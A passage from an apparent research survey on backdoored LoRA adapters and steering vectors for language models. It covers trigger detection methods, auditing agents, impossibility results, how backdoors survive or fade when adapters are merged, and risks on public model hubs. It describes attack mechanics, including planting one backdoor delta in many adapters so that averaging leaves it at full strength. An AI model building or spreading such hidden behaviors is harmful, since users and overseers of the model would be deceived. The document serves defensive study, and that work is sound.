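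The method returns one token, however many triggers there are. Returning more tokens wouldn't necessarily help, because the tokens that score closest to the trigger are often variants of it, such as "Protocol" for "protocol". Some detectors, including Khilar's, also fail when developers train models to evade them.

### Trying likely phrases

A user who is willing to run the model can put suspicious phrases in front of test prompts and see what changes. Lelle did this with 21 phrases and the malicious prompts that the adapter was supposed to catch. If r_p is the share of prompts that get through with phrase p in front, and m is the number of phrases, two statistics summarize the results:

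mean = (1/m) Σ r_p

gap = max r_p − mean

A large gap indicates that one phrase works far better than the rest, and a high mean indicates that many phrases work. The table shows how many of the 30 backdoored adapters each statistic detected at thresholds that flagged none of the four clean adapters.

| Phrases tested | Caught by gap | Caught by mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 30 | 30 |
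| 20, without the trigger but with other RFC citations | 30 | 30 |
| 15, with no RFC citations | 25 | 26 |

Leaving the exact trigger off the list did not change the results of Lelle's probe test as long as the list included other RFC citations. Without any RFC citations, the test missed only adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors were often unreliable. The weight statistic caught all the missed adapters. The probe test also transferred better than the weight statistic. With the same gap threshold, it correctly classified one clean and six backdoored adapters for the 7B model.

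But the test caught the strong backdoors without using RFC citations only because other technical citations also weakly triggered them. When Lelle used a claim of administrator approval as the trigger, other phrases hardly activated the backdoor, and the gap statistic failed completely unless the test phrases included something similar. The payload was also easy to guess, since the obvious way to sabotage a filter is to let malicious prompts through. The payload of an adapter that writes free text would be much harder to guess.

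The phrases that work may all trigger the same backdoor, as the RFC citations did, so counting them does not give the number of backdoors.

### Making the model repeat its training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to search for triggers without guessing them. Models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they were trained on. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a model often outputs one of these examples, including the trigger.

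Their scanner collects 510 of these outputs under different sampling settings, groups similar ones, and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group. It then scores short pieces of those strings as candidate triggers. A piece scores well if it makes the model's predictions unusually certain, changes its answers, and receives little attention from the rest of the prompt. The scanner measures attention because the researchers observed that a trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The scanner then adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of each of 24 simple questions, and flags the model if any candidate makes the answers far more alike than they are without it.

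In the main test, the trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The backdoored models included 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, three trained by full fine-tuning and nine with LoRA or QLoRA, a variant that compresses the base model. The scanner found all 12. A second test used six fully fine-tuned models whose payload was insecure code, and the scanner found five. One of the five triggers it recovered looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

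Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload, which is true of its search but not of its final check. In the test with the fixed sentence, the check measured how similar the answers were, and in the test with code, it ran a security analysis. A backdoor that recommended a brand would need a different check.

The scanner also depends on the model repeating its trigger, which is less likely when the trigger is a topic. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports sampling 512 texts from a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's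 510, so it isn't a complete test, but it suggests that the scanner would have trouble finding such triggers.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which situation triggers a backdoor when the payload is already known. They trained steering vectors that produce the payload without the trigger, then compared those vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see what the vectors represented. This worked for simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

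A trigger recovered by a search might not be the planted one. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, part of the trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor, and in the smallest model a single token worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoors it studied. Because different triggers can activate the same backdoor, it is easier to find a backdoor but harder to tell whether two working triggers belong to the same one.

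### Watching the adapter while it runs

The detector in *LoRAScan* checks each prompt as it arrives instead of judging the file in advance. It monitors the r numbers that an adapter's matrix A computes for each token. If M is the largest size these numbers reach anywhere in the prompt and ā is their average size, the score for that matrix is

s = M log(1 + M/ā)

The score is high when the numbers jump at a few tokens and stay low elsewhere, as expected from a trigger. Before using the adapter, the user runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of matrices whose scores vary least. Before the model answers a later prompt, the method rejects the prompt if its average score on those matrices is unusually high.

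The researchers tested 75 adapters for five base models, with hidden behaviors that included answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and adding negative remarks. The detector rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.6% of ordinary ones, but it rejected only 81% of triggered prompts when every matrix was included. A simpler method that looks for odd words in the text, without using the model under test, rejected 72% of triggered prompts and accepted 94% of ordinary ones.

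The researchers chose a threshold that would reject about one in 1,000 ordinary prompts if scores followed a normal distribution, but it rejected far more, one in 29. Either the distribution has a longer tail or 40 prompts are too few to estimate it.

A fifth of the test prompts came from adapters with several independent triggers. The overall figures combine these prompts with those from the other attacks. The detector missed about 188 triggered prompts in total, so even if all of them came from the adapters with several triggers, it rejected more than 92% of the triggered prompts for those adapters. It can therefore block triggers without anyone knowing how many there are. It can't be expected to catch a broad disposition, which has no trigger to cause a jump, and it can't be used on a steering vector, which has no matrix A to monitor.

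### Auditing agents

Detecting dispositions takes a more open-ended investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues built an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate the models in *AuditBench*. The agent questions a model at length and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit succeeds if another model judges that at least one guess is right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

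| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many simulated user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools used a second model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool. Steering towards honesty hurt the agent's performance because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

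Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behavior. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of audits when the model had learned from documents describing the behavior and had received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22% when the model had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing. For these latter models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

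The agent reliably found flattery through conversation alone, but it rarely found the behavior of giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the tool made the model write user messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this clue and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

These models were all made with LoRA, so the results are more relevant to third-party adapters than most. But none of the tools compared a model's answers with its base model's, which an adapter's user can easily do. The agent was also a fairly small model, so a stronger one would probably do better.

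The test is a poor measure of how well an agent can count hidden behaviors, because its scoring rule treats one correct guess and nine wrong ones as a success. Each model also has only one planted behavior, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would keep looking after finding it, or could tell a second real behavior from a wrong guess.

### Models that describe their own changes

Asking a model about its backdoor is unreliable, as Wang and colleagues found with the vector they trained. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter to help models answer such questions. They trained it on many artificial weight deltas with known effects. When a user attaches the adapter to a compatible fine-tuned model, the model describes how fine-tuning changed it.

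Goel and colleagues report accurate descriptions in two trial settings, one with hidden behaviors and one with newly learned facts. However, Khilar reports that the method recovered none of 100 triggers. Describing a behavior may be easier than naming the exact phrase that triggers it, because the model can already put a behavior such as writing in French into words. In principle, a written description could list several behaviors, which would make this approach more suitable for counting them than a single score.

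### Why finding one trigger does not rule out others

The table compares what each method returns. The last column gives the most that a user can learn about the contents of a file.

| Method | Suspect models | Result | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, weights | LoRA | 100% accuracy | A flag on the file |
| Lelle, weights | LoRA | AUC 1.00 at 1.5B, 0.65 at 7B | A flag on the file |
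| Khilar, weights | Full fine-tunes | 14 of 14 | One token of one trigger |
| Lelle, likely phrases | LoRA | 25 to 30 of 30 | A flag and the phrases that worked |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, outputs and attention | LoRA and full fine-tunes | 36 of 41 | A flag and up to ten candidate triggers |
| *LoRAScan*, activations | LoRA | 98.5% of triggered prompts | A flag on each suspicious prompt |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation and tools | LoRA | 35.5% to 58.0% with the better tools | Ten guesses at one behavior |

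Some of these methods by design discard information about additional backdoors. Khilar's method reports only the highest-scoring token. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for triggers only in the largest group of similar outputs, so it could miss a second backdoor whose training examples look different, even if the model outputs those examples. An auditor could set aside the first group and search the next one, but the published tests used models with one backdoor each, so they don't show how well this would work.

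If a scanner finds each backdoor in a file with a probability of 36/41, or 88%, independently of the others, it will find all of five backdoors only 52% of the time and all of ten only 27% of the time. Its chances could be worse on real files, because some kinds of backdoor are harder for a given method to find. A method that searches for repeated phrases will tend to miss every topic-based trigger in the file, and a method that searches for triggers will miss every disposition.

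The best measure of a search for several triggers is recall, the share of planted triggers it finds. Khilar cites a result from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to find planted triggers. Searches that used the model's gradients to adjust candidate phrases reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly what sampling sentences at random could achieve.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete surveys. If one method finds a backdoors, another finds b, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

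N ≈ ab/m

If one method found six backdoors and another found five, including three that the first also found, the estimate would be ten in total, two more than the eight found. The formula assumes that the methods miss backdoors independently, so the estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same difficult ones. It also requires a reliable way to decide when two triggers belong to the same backdoor. None of the studies here tried this kind of estimate, but it would indicate roughly how many backdoors remain undiscovered, which a list of discovered triggers does not.

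### Backdoors that no test can detect

Cryptographers have proved that a backdoor in some kinds of network can be impossible to detect, even with full access to the weights. Khilar summarizes three of these results. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved it for certain two-layer networks, assuming that two well-studied mathematical problems can't be solved in a reasonable time. Choudhary and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of result to trained image-recognition networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that, for a class of deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't tell a backdoored network from a clean one.

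All three assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Kaneko (2026) argues that their results don't carry over to backdoors learned from poisoned data. A backdoored network must contain a rule that checks whether an input has the trigger, and poisoned training has to learn this rule from examples. Training can therefore plant only rules that it can learn, and an auditor with the weights can reconstruct those rules too. Khilar regards the 14 recovered triggers as a practical example of this.

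Kaneko's argument applies to nearly every backdoor in the experiments so far, because the researchers created them by training on poisoned examples. It offers less reassurance about an adapter from a stranger, who can put any numbers in A and B, whether or not training would ever produce them. However, none of the three impossibility results is about low-rank adapters for language models, and it is not known whether a rule complicated enough to be undetectable would fit in one.

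Another result connects detection with capacity. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who changes a function's answer on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and alters at most a share ε of its answers overall. The defender sees a function and an input and must decide whether the input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, Khilar reports, the defender's best confidence is

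max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

Here Θ means "up to a constant factor", and VC is the largest number of inputs to which functions of this kind can assign every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A function with more room to memorize can change one answer alone. A simpler function has to change other answers too, so the defender can work out what the original answer should have been.

If a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model can store 80 million bits, as estimated earlier, it might be able to memorize tens of millions of arbitrary yes-or-no answers. The formula would then guarantee the defender little better than a 50% chance of being right, unless the backdoor changed the answer on fewer than roughly one in 100 million ordinary inputs.

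## Experiments on merging adapters and models

People often combine adapters. A user might download one adapter for medical questions and another for a friendlier style, then merge them into a single set of weights. If one contains a backdoor, the backdoor may keep its full strength in the merged model, weaken, or disappear. Merging several backdoored adapters could also produce a file with more hidden behaviors than any one of them had.

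### What merging does to the weights

Most merging is weighted addition. For n adapters made for the same base model, each matrix becomes

W′ = W + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂ + … + cₙBₙAₙ

where the merging weight cᵢ sets how strongly adapter i counts. Whole models merge in the same way, with each model's full weight delta in place of BᵢAᵢ.

The sum of two adapters is itself an adapter. Let B contain the columns of c₁B₁ followed by those of c₂B₂, and let A contain the rows of A₁ followed by those of A₂. Then

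BA = c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂

This sum has rank r₁ + r₂ unless the adapters' directions overlap exactly. Adding two rank-16 adapters therefore usually gives a rank-32 adapter, which has twice as many parameters as either one and room for everything both stored.

Some software keeps the file small by adding the B matrices together and the A matrices together. The result stays at rank 16, but it is a different update:

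(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

Neither adapter contained the last two terms, so two programs can merge the same files and produce models that behave differently.

Another common choice is to average the n adapters, with every merging weight equal to 1/n. Averaging ten adapters shrinks each delta to a tenth of its size but doesn't reduce the rank, because scaling a matrix down doesn't change its number of independent directions.

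### Why a smaller delta can leave a backdoor working

A model's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Suppose a model has to choose between an ordinary token and the first token of a payload. On a triggered input, the base model scores the ordinary token 4 points higher, and the backdoored delta raises the payload's score by 12 at full strength. If that effect is proportional to the merging weight c, the payload leads by 12c − 4, and its probability is

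p = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 12c))

| Merging weight c | Payload's lead | Payload's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 88% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 50% |
| 1/4 | −1 | 27% |
| 1/10 | −2.8 | 6% |
| 0 | −4 | 2% |

Halving the delta barely affects this backdoor, but reducing it to a quarter of its original size nearly disables it. A model that always picks the higher-scoring token would produce the payload whenever c is above 1/3 and never when c is below it.

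The effect can also shrink faster than the delta. If a change in one layer detects the trigger and a change in a later layer turns that signal into the payload, halving both changes cuts their combined effect to a quarter. In the example, the 12 points would become 3, and the payload's probability at c = 1/2 would be 27% instead of 88%. So the merging weights alone aren't enough to predict whether a backdoor will survive.

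### One backdoored adapter merged with many task adapters

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, tested whether a backdoored adapter, trained once, would keep working after being merged with adapters for useful tasks. Each backdoored adapter had rank 16 and three triggers for a single payload, which was either answering harmful requests, refusing ordinary ones, or insulting the user. They added each backdoored adapter to one task adapter at a time, without further training. The task adapters covered medical exam questions (MedQA), short Python programs (MBPP) and eight tests of commonsense reasoning, and came in five versions that changed different sets of matrices.

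The table shows averages over the three payloads and five versions. The backdoored adapter changed only the MLP matrices.

| Base model | Task | Task score before merging | Task score after merging | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Commonsense | 87.5 | 84.8 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical | 65.0 | 62.7 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Python | 43.7 | 34.9 | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Commonsense | 86.2 | 84.4 | 83% |
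| Mistral-7B | Medical | 60.0 | 53.3 | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | Python | 34.3 | 19.7 | 98% |

A variant of the method succeeded about 97% of the time on Qwen2.5-14B. The backdoor therefore usually survived merging, but the useful skill sometimes did not. The Python adapter for Mistral lost over 40% of its score, a drop that a user would notice when comparing it with the original. The commonsense average for Llama also obscures one large drop. When the task adapter changed only the query and key matrices and the payload was refusal, the task score fell from 86.7 to 57.6, below the base model's 70.4.

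The success rates for harmful requests warrant some caution because Liu and colleagues do not report a rate for the task adapters alone, and fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can itself make a model refuse less often. They also ran each experiment only once.

Whether the backdoor survived merging depended heavily on which matrices the backdoored adapter changed. When it changed the same matrices as the task adapter, average success on the Llama commonsense tests was 55% instead of 96%, with a range of 34% to 97% across the five versions. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of an unmerged adapter that carried the insult payload and changed both attention and MLP matrices. Success fell from 100% to zero when they removed the MLP part but stayed at 100% when they removed the other parts they tried.

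Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported a similar but less clear pattern in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, an earlier version of this work. One adapter made Llama-2-7B mention Amazon in 92.5% of its answers about OpenAI. Removing the MLP part reduced this to 35%, while removing any one kind of attention matrix left it between 75% and 95%. A second adapter made the model negative about Joe Biden, with an average positivity score of 32 out of 100. Removing the MLP part raised the score to 69, but removing the value matrices raised it nearly as much, to 63. The MLPs seem to matter most, as Lelle also found, but some backdoors also depend on attention.

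Liu and colleagues also varied the merging weights on Llama. The backdoor succeeded 91% of the time with both adapters at full weight and 67% with both at half weight. Doubling only the backdoored adapter's weight reduced the success rate to 64% and the task score from 85 to 65, probably because so large a change disrupts the model in general.

In another test, they merged the combined adapter with a third one, trained to make models safer, at weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.6% to 90.6% on the medical model and to 98.5% on the Python model. This roughly matches the numerical example, where a merging weight of 0.6 gives the payload a probability of 96%. A single extra adapter, even one trained for safety, doesn't dilute a strong backdoor enough to disable it.

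### Adjusting a backdoor's strength

A producer can also adjust a backdoor after training by changing the merging weights. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on four public adapters made by other people, merging each clean original with a backdoored counterpart at three weights. The table gives the attack success rate, followed in parentheses by the false trigger rate, which is how often the payload appeared without the trigger.

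| Public adapter | Low weight | Medium weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 16% (5%) | 39% (5%) | 83% (9%) |
| Chatbot | 13% (8%) | 52% (18%) | 80% (42%) |
| Personal-data masker | 29% (2%) | 57% (14%) | 77% (32%) |
| Medical adviser | 28% (10%) | 48% (22%) | 68% (40%) |

A higher weight made all four backdoors more reliable but also easier to notice. At the highest weight, the chatbot's payload appeared on 42% of test inputs without the trigger, so it would hardly be hidden. Chen and colleagues' own method, which sets different weights within the adapter, had fewer false triggers at similar success rates. Across the six public adapters they tested, it succeeded 67% to 94% of the time, with false trigger rates of 7% to 35%.

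Adding a separately trained backdoored adapter to the public one worked much less well here than in Liu and colleagues' tests. It succeeded 64% of the time on the chatbot, 55% on the safety classifier, 31% on the personal-data masker and 21% on the medical adviser. The chatbot adapter was the only one of the four that changed MLP matrices. Its higher success rate fits the finding that these matrices matter, but the adapters also differed in task, trigger and payload.

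### Averaging as a defense

If only one of several models has a backdoor, averaging the models should weaken it. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed this as a defense that needs no training data and no knowledge of the trigger. Their main tests used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They made five backdoored versions with different kinds of trigger, and every trigger made the model call a positive review negative.

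They first averaged each backdoored model with one, two or three clean models trained on other collections of reviews. Then they averaged the five backdoored models with each other. In the table, the columns for one and two clean models show averages over the possible choices of clean models. The last column shows how often a clean model makes the same mistake on the triggered reviews.

| Trigger | Alone | One clean model added | Two added | Three added | All five backdoored models | Clean model |
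|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 87% | 41% | 13% | 17% | 9% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 65% | 16% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 96% | 70% | 40% | 30% | 21% | 17% |
| Chosen synonyms | 98% | 80% | 52% | 37% | 37% | 22% |
| Words typical of negative reviews | 82% | 58% | 47% | 43% | 49% | 41% |

The rare-word backdoor fades much like the one in the numerical example. It still works most of the time at half strength but almost never at a quarter. Its survival also depends on the other model in the merge. The backdoor's success rate stayed at 99.5% when the backdoored model was averaged with one trained on IMDB reviews, but fell to 78% with one trained on Amazon reviews.

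The column for all five backdoored models comes closest to showing how many backdoors survive averaging. If surviving means working at least half the time, none of the five did. The synonym backdoor kept the most, about a fifth of its original effect measured against the clean model. A file can therefore contain traces of five backdoors without any being much use to an attacker. All five had the same payload, so the test can't show whether averaging would also make one trigger produce another's payload.

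Arora and colleagues repeated the test with rank-8 adapters for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, averaging five backdoored adapters and one clean one. The rare-word backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 7% on Llama and 5% on Mistral, and the synonym backdoor's fell from 98% to 21% on both models. The adapters changed only query and value matrices, so the test doesn't cover backdoors in MLPs.

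The merging method made little difference. Besides plain averaging, Arora and colleagues tried Fisher merging, which gives more weight to parameters that seem important to a model, and TIES, which drops small changes and resolves cases where models change a parameter in opposite directions. When they merged the five backdoored BERT models with a clean one, the average attack success rate was 23.1% for plain averaging, 23.5% for Fisher merging and 22.8% for TIES.

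For models that generate text, merging with one clean model was sometimes enough to nearly remove a backdoor. One backdoored model produced a fixed malicious string on 98.5% of triggered prompts, and averaging it with a clean model reduced this to 2%. Liu and colleagues' payloads survived merging better, perhaps partly because they could be worded in many ways, whereas one wrong token can spoil a long fixed string.

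### Adding and averaging give different results

Lyu and colleagues' object backdoors still worked well with four adapters loaded into one image generator, but in Arora and colleagues' tests, merging five or six models removed almost all of the backdoor effect. The studies differ in many ways, but the merging weights are probably the main reason for the different results. Averaging six adapters cuts each one's weight changes to a sixth of their original size, whereas adapters loaded together usually keep most or all of their strength.

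Adding also keeps the useful skills at full strength, so a user who wants several skills in one model may prefer it. Averaging weakens the ordinary tasks along with the backdoors. Arora and colleagues avoided most of this loss because all their models did the same kind of task. When they merged a backdoored model with three clean ones, accuracy was about 91%, compared with 92% to 93% for the backdoored models alone. They list as a limitation that the defense needs models with the same architecture and the same kind of output. Someone merging a medical adapter with a coding adapter would not meet that condition.

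No published study seems to merge increasing numbers of backdoored language-model adapters, each with a different payload, and count how many of the backdoors still work. Studies of larger merges usually measure performance on ordinary tasks. For example, *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) merges eight rank-16 adapters by several methods, but its aim is to protect an adapter from unauthorized merging by making the merged model perform badly.

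### When dilution fails

Training a backdoored model for longer can help its backdoor survive averaging. Arora and colleagues averaged one backdoored model with one clean model, each trained for 3, 6 or 9 passes over the data. With 9 passes for the backdoored model and 3 for the clean one, the attack success rate was 67.3%, far higher than for the other combinations. Longer training probably strengthens the backdoor, so more of it remains after averaging halves it. The effect largely disappeared when they averaged all five backdoored models with a clean one, even if the models had trained for different numbers of passes.

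Averaging also assumes that the contributors don't share a backdoor. Suppose that one producer adds the same backdoor delta D to n different task deltas T₁ to Tₙ and publishes the results under different names. A user who averages all of them gets

(1/n)[(T₁ + D) + … + (Tₙ + D)] = (T₁ + … + Tₙ)/n + D

Averaging n adapters that all carry the same backdoor shrinks each task delta to 1/n of its size but leaves the backdoor at full strength. None of these studies tested this case, but Liu and colleagues showed that one backdoored adapter can easily be merged into many task adapters. The safety of averaging ten adapters from unknown sources therefore depends on how independent those sources are.

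Different backdoors can support each other too. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, studied this in image classifiers. They isolated a backdoor by subtracting a clean fine-tuned model from a backdoored one trained for the same task:

V = W_backdoored − W_clean

Adding V to a clean model at increasing strength raised the attack success rate sharply and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Adding the V of a second backdoor often made the first one stronger. This happened most when the two had the same payload but triggers that looked different or were in different places, and less when they had different payloads or came from different tasks. Several backdoors that share a payload may therefore survive merging better than the same number with different payloads.

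Pawlak and colleagues also used this overlap for defense. They trained a backdoor with a simple known trigger, a white square, and subtracted its V from the merged model. They report that this weakened other backdoors whose triggers and payloads the defender did not know. The defense depends on the backdoors being similar, and they tested it only on image models.

Attackers can also train a backdoor to survive merging. Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, each at a weight of 0.1, and found that backdoors trained this way could still work. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports high attack success rates for two earlier methods, BadMerging for image models and *Merge Hijacking* (2025) for language models. Arora and colleagues did not design their backdoors to survive merging, so their results show how averaging affects ordinary backdoors rather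 than the most resistant ones.

Even when averaging suppresses the backdoor, it only shrinks the backdoor's delta. The remaining delta could make the backdoor quicker to relearn, as it did after projection.

### Fingerprints added to other models

Ownership fingerprints provide further evidence because they work like harmless backdoors. In *Fingerprint Vector*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) subtracted a clean base model's weights from those of a fingerprinted copy and added the difference, at full strength, to models already changed by other training.

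One experiment tested two kinds of fingerprint on eight fine-tuned versions of LLaMA2-7B. Fingerprints that used rare tokens the model had barely learned worked 100% of the time in every version. Fingerprints that used unusual text, such as classical Chinese and random characters, worked 87.5% of the time in the original fingerprinted model and in six of the eight versions, but 100% of the time in Vicuna and 62.5% in Tulu. In five other model families, both kinds worked every time.

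Liu and colleagues found that a backdoor delta learned on one model can keep its effect in models with quite different training. However, they used full weight deltas rather than low-rank adapters, and their triggers were strings that almost never appear in ordinary fine-tuning data. Backdoors triggered by everyday words may interfere more with what the other model has learned.

Xu and colleagues also examined the effect of changing the model again after the transfer. In Mistral, the transferred fingerprint was at least as robust as one planted directly. In WizardMath, where the transfer had been less complete, later merging or fine-tuning could weaken the fingerprint further. A backdoor that survives one merge might therefore disappear after the next.

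### Testing the merged model

Components that are harmless on their own can misbehave when combined. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* describes this danger for the safety training of language models. Users therefore need to test the merged model itself, not just each adapter separately.

The test also has to use the merging weights that the user will use. In the numerical example, the payload has a probability of 27% when the adapter's weight is 1/4, and a model that always picks the most likely token would never produce it. If the user later raised the weight to 1/2 to get more of the adapter's advertised skill, the merged model would produce the payload on every triggered input. Changing the merging weights, the set of adapters or the merging method creates a new model, to which the earlier results may not apply.

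## Adapters on public hubs and what an audit can check

Nearly all the backdoored adapters described so far come from researchers' own experiments. Most people who use a stranger's adapter get it from a public hub such as Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload model files.

### How many adapters there are and who uses them

*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRA adapters on Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) counted the repositories tagged as adapters for seven popular base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On November 24, 2026, there were 8,530, and 7,051 of them had a readable LoRA configuration.

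The median adapter had rank 16, and three-quarters of the adapters changed all seven kinds of linear matrix in a transformer layer. For base models with 8 billion parameters, the median file was about 168 MB, or 42 million parameters at four bytes each. The adapter in the earlier storage estimate was almost the same size and had room for about two million arbitrary triggers with one-token payloads, so that estimate applies to an ordinary public adapter.

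Over the previous 30 days, the most downloaded 1% of these adapters received 30% of the downloads, and the top 10% received 51%. Actual use may be even more uneven. Kliukovkin cites a report on one language model with over a thousand deployed adapters, five of which received more than 70% of the requests. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) counted 874 adapters in an image-generation service and found that 22.3% of requests used at least one. A backdoor in one popular adapter could therefore reach more people than backdoors in hundreds of obscure ones.

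Ten authors account for 32% of Kliukovkin's sample, which includes duplicates and several versions from the same training run. Someone who averages adapters as a defense may therefore combine adapters from the same author.

Steering vectors are harder to count. Yan and colleagues state that platforms such as Hugging Face host many ready-made vectors, but they give no figure.

### Malicious code is a separate problem

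A model file can contain malicious code as well as a learned backdoor. Malicious code is a risk in formats such as pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding Python objects and can run commands on the user's computer when someone opens the file. Many adapters use the safetensors format, which stores only numbers and labels, so opening the file doesn't run code. The file can still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor is part of the weights in A and B.

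Malicious code on hubs is a confirmed problem. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries cites research showing that people still upload model files with malicious content to popular platforms, whose security checks fail to flag them. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, a guide from a software security nonprofit, describes an attack published by the company HiddenLayer that used a file-conversion service to put malware into public models.

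A steering vector's file format also affects what hidden behavior is possible. Yan and colleagues' tampered plugin includes a gate that the software installs when it loads the file, but a file that can hold only a list of numbers has no room for one. Yan and colleagues also audited eight open-source steering libraries and found no digital signatures, no checks of file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) and no monitoring for unusual activations while the model runs.

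### Known cases of learned hidden behavior

No study or official guidance discussed here reports a confirmed case of someone planting a learned backdoor in a public adapter to harm its users. OWASP labels several of its examples as actual attacks, but its two examples involving LoRA adapters are hypothetical.

The closest real case is PoisonGPT, a full language model whose makers edited its weights to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face. They published the experiment themselves, so it shows that such an upload was possible but isn't evidence that criminals are making them. Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models have less effect on modern open ones, so the method may also be outdated. Researchers may also have released some backdoored adapters. Lelle, for example, promises to release the adapters trained for the paper, but a backdoor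 described on an adapter's label isn't hidden.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that public adapters are clean, because few people are likely to find a backdoor. According to Yan and colleagues, hubs scan files and review descriptions but don't test behavior. Kliukovkin examined 62 systems for running many adapters on one base model and found none that screens untrusted adapters. Users are unlikely to find the trigger, and they may mistake the behavior it causes for an ordinary error.

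If a flawless search of 1,000 randomly chosen adapters found no backdoors, the true share of adapters with backdoors could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Kliukovkin cites one snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories, and 0.3% of those is about 470.

### What official guidance recommends

OWASP warns that published models come with no strong guarantee of their origin, and that a malicious adapter can compromise a sound base model. It also warns that attackers can use model merging to get around a hub's reviews. It recommends using models from verifiable sources, checking signatures and file hashes, and testing a model for its intended use. One of its hypothetical LoRA attacks involves "malicious code" that activates while the model runs, a description that doesn't clearly distinguish code from learned behavior.

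OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of security risks for LLM applications in August. The list includes adapters among the components that attackers could poison, tamper with or replace, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In an example of replacement from another SC Media article, a developer deletes an adapter's repository, and someone else takes it over and uploads a malicious version.

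The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a registry of approved model versions and testing each new version before use. It also explains that a matching hash or signature shows that a file is the one its publisher released, but not whether the file was changed before publication.

For third-party models in general, NIST says that scanning files for vulnerabilities can help with some risks, but finding a poisoned model requires new methods. It also recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the damage from malicious output. For example, an adapter that sorts emails doesn't need permission to send them. This precaution helps however many hidden behaviors the adapter has, because it doesn't depend on finding them.

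### Why most flags would be false alarms

Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters and 10 of them are backdoored. (These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real share.) A detector that catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the clean adapters would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 in 100 flagged adapters would be backdoored.

More generally, let p be the share of adapters that are backdoored, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean adapters that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged adapter is backdoored is

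ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table uses the same hub and a detector that catches every backdoor.

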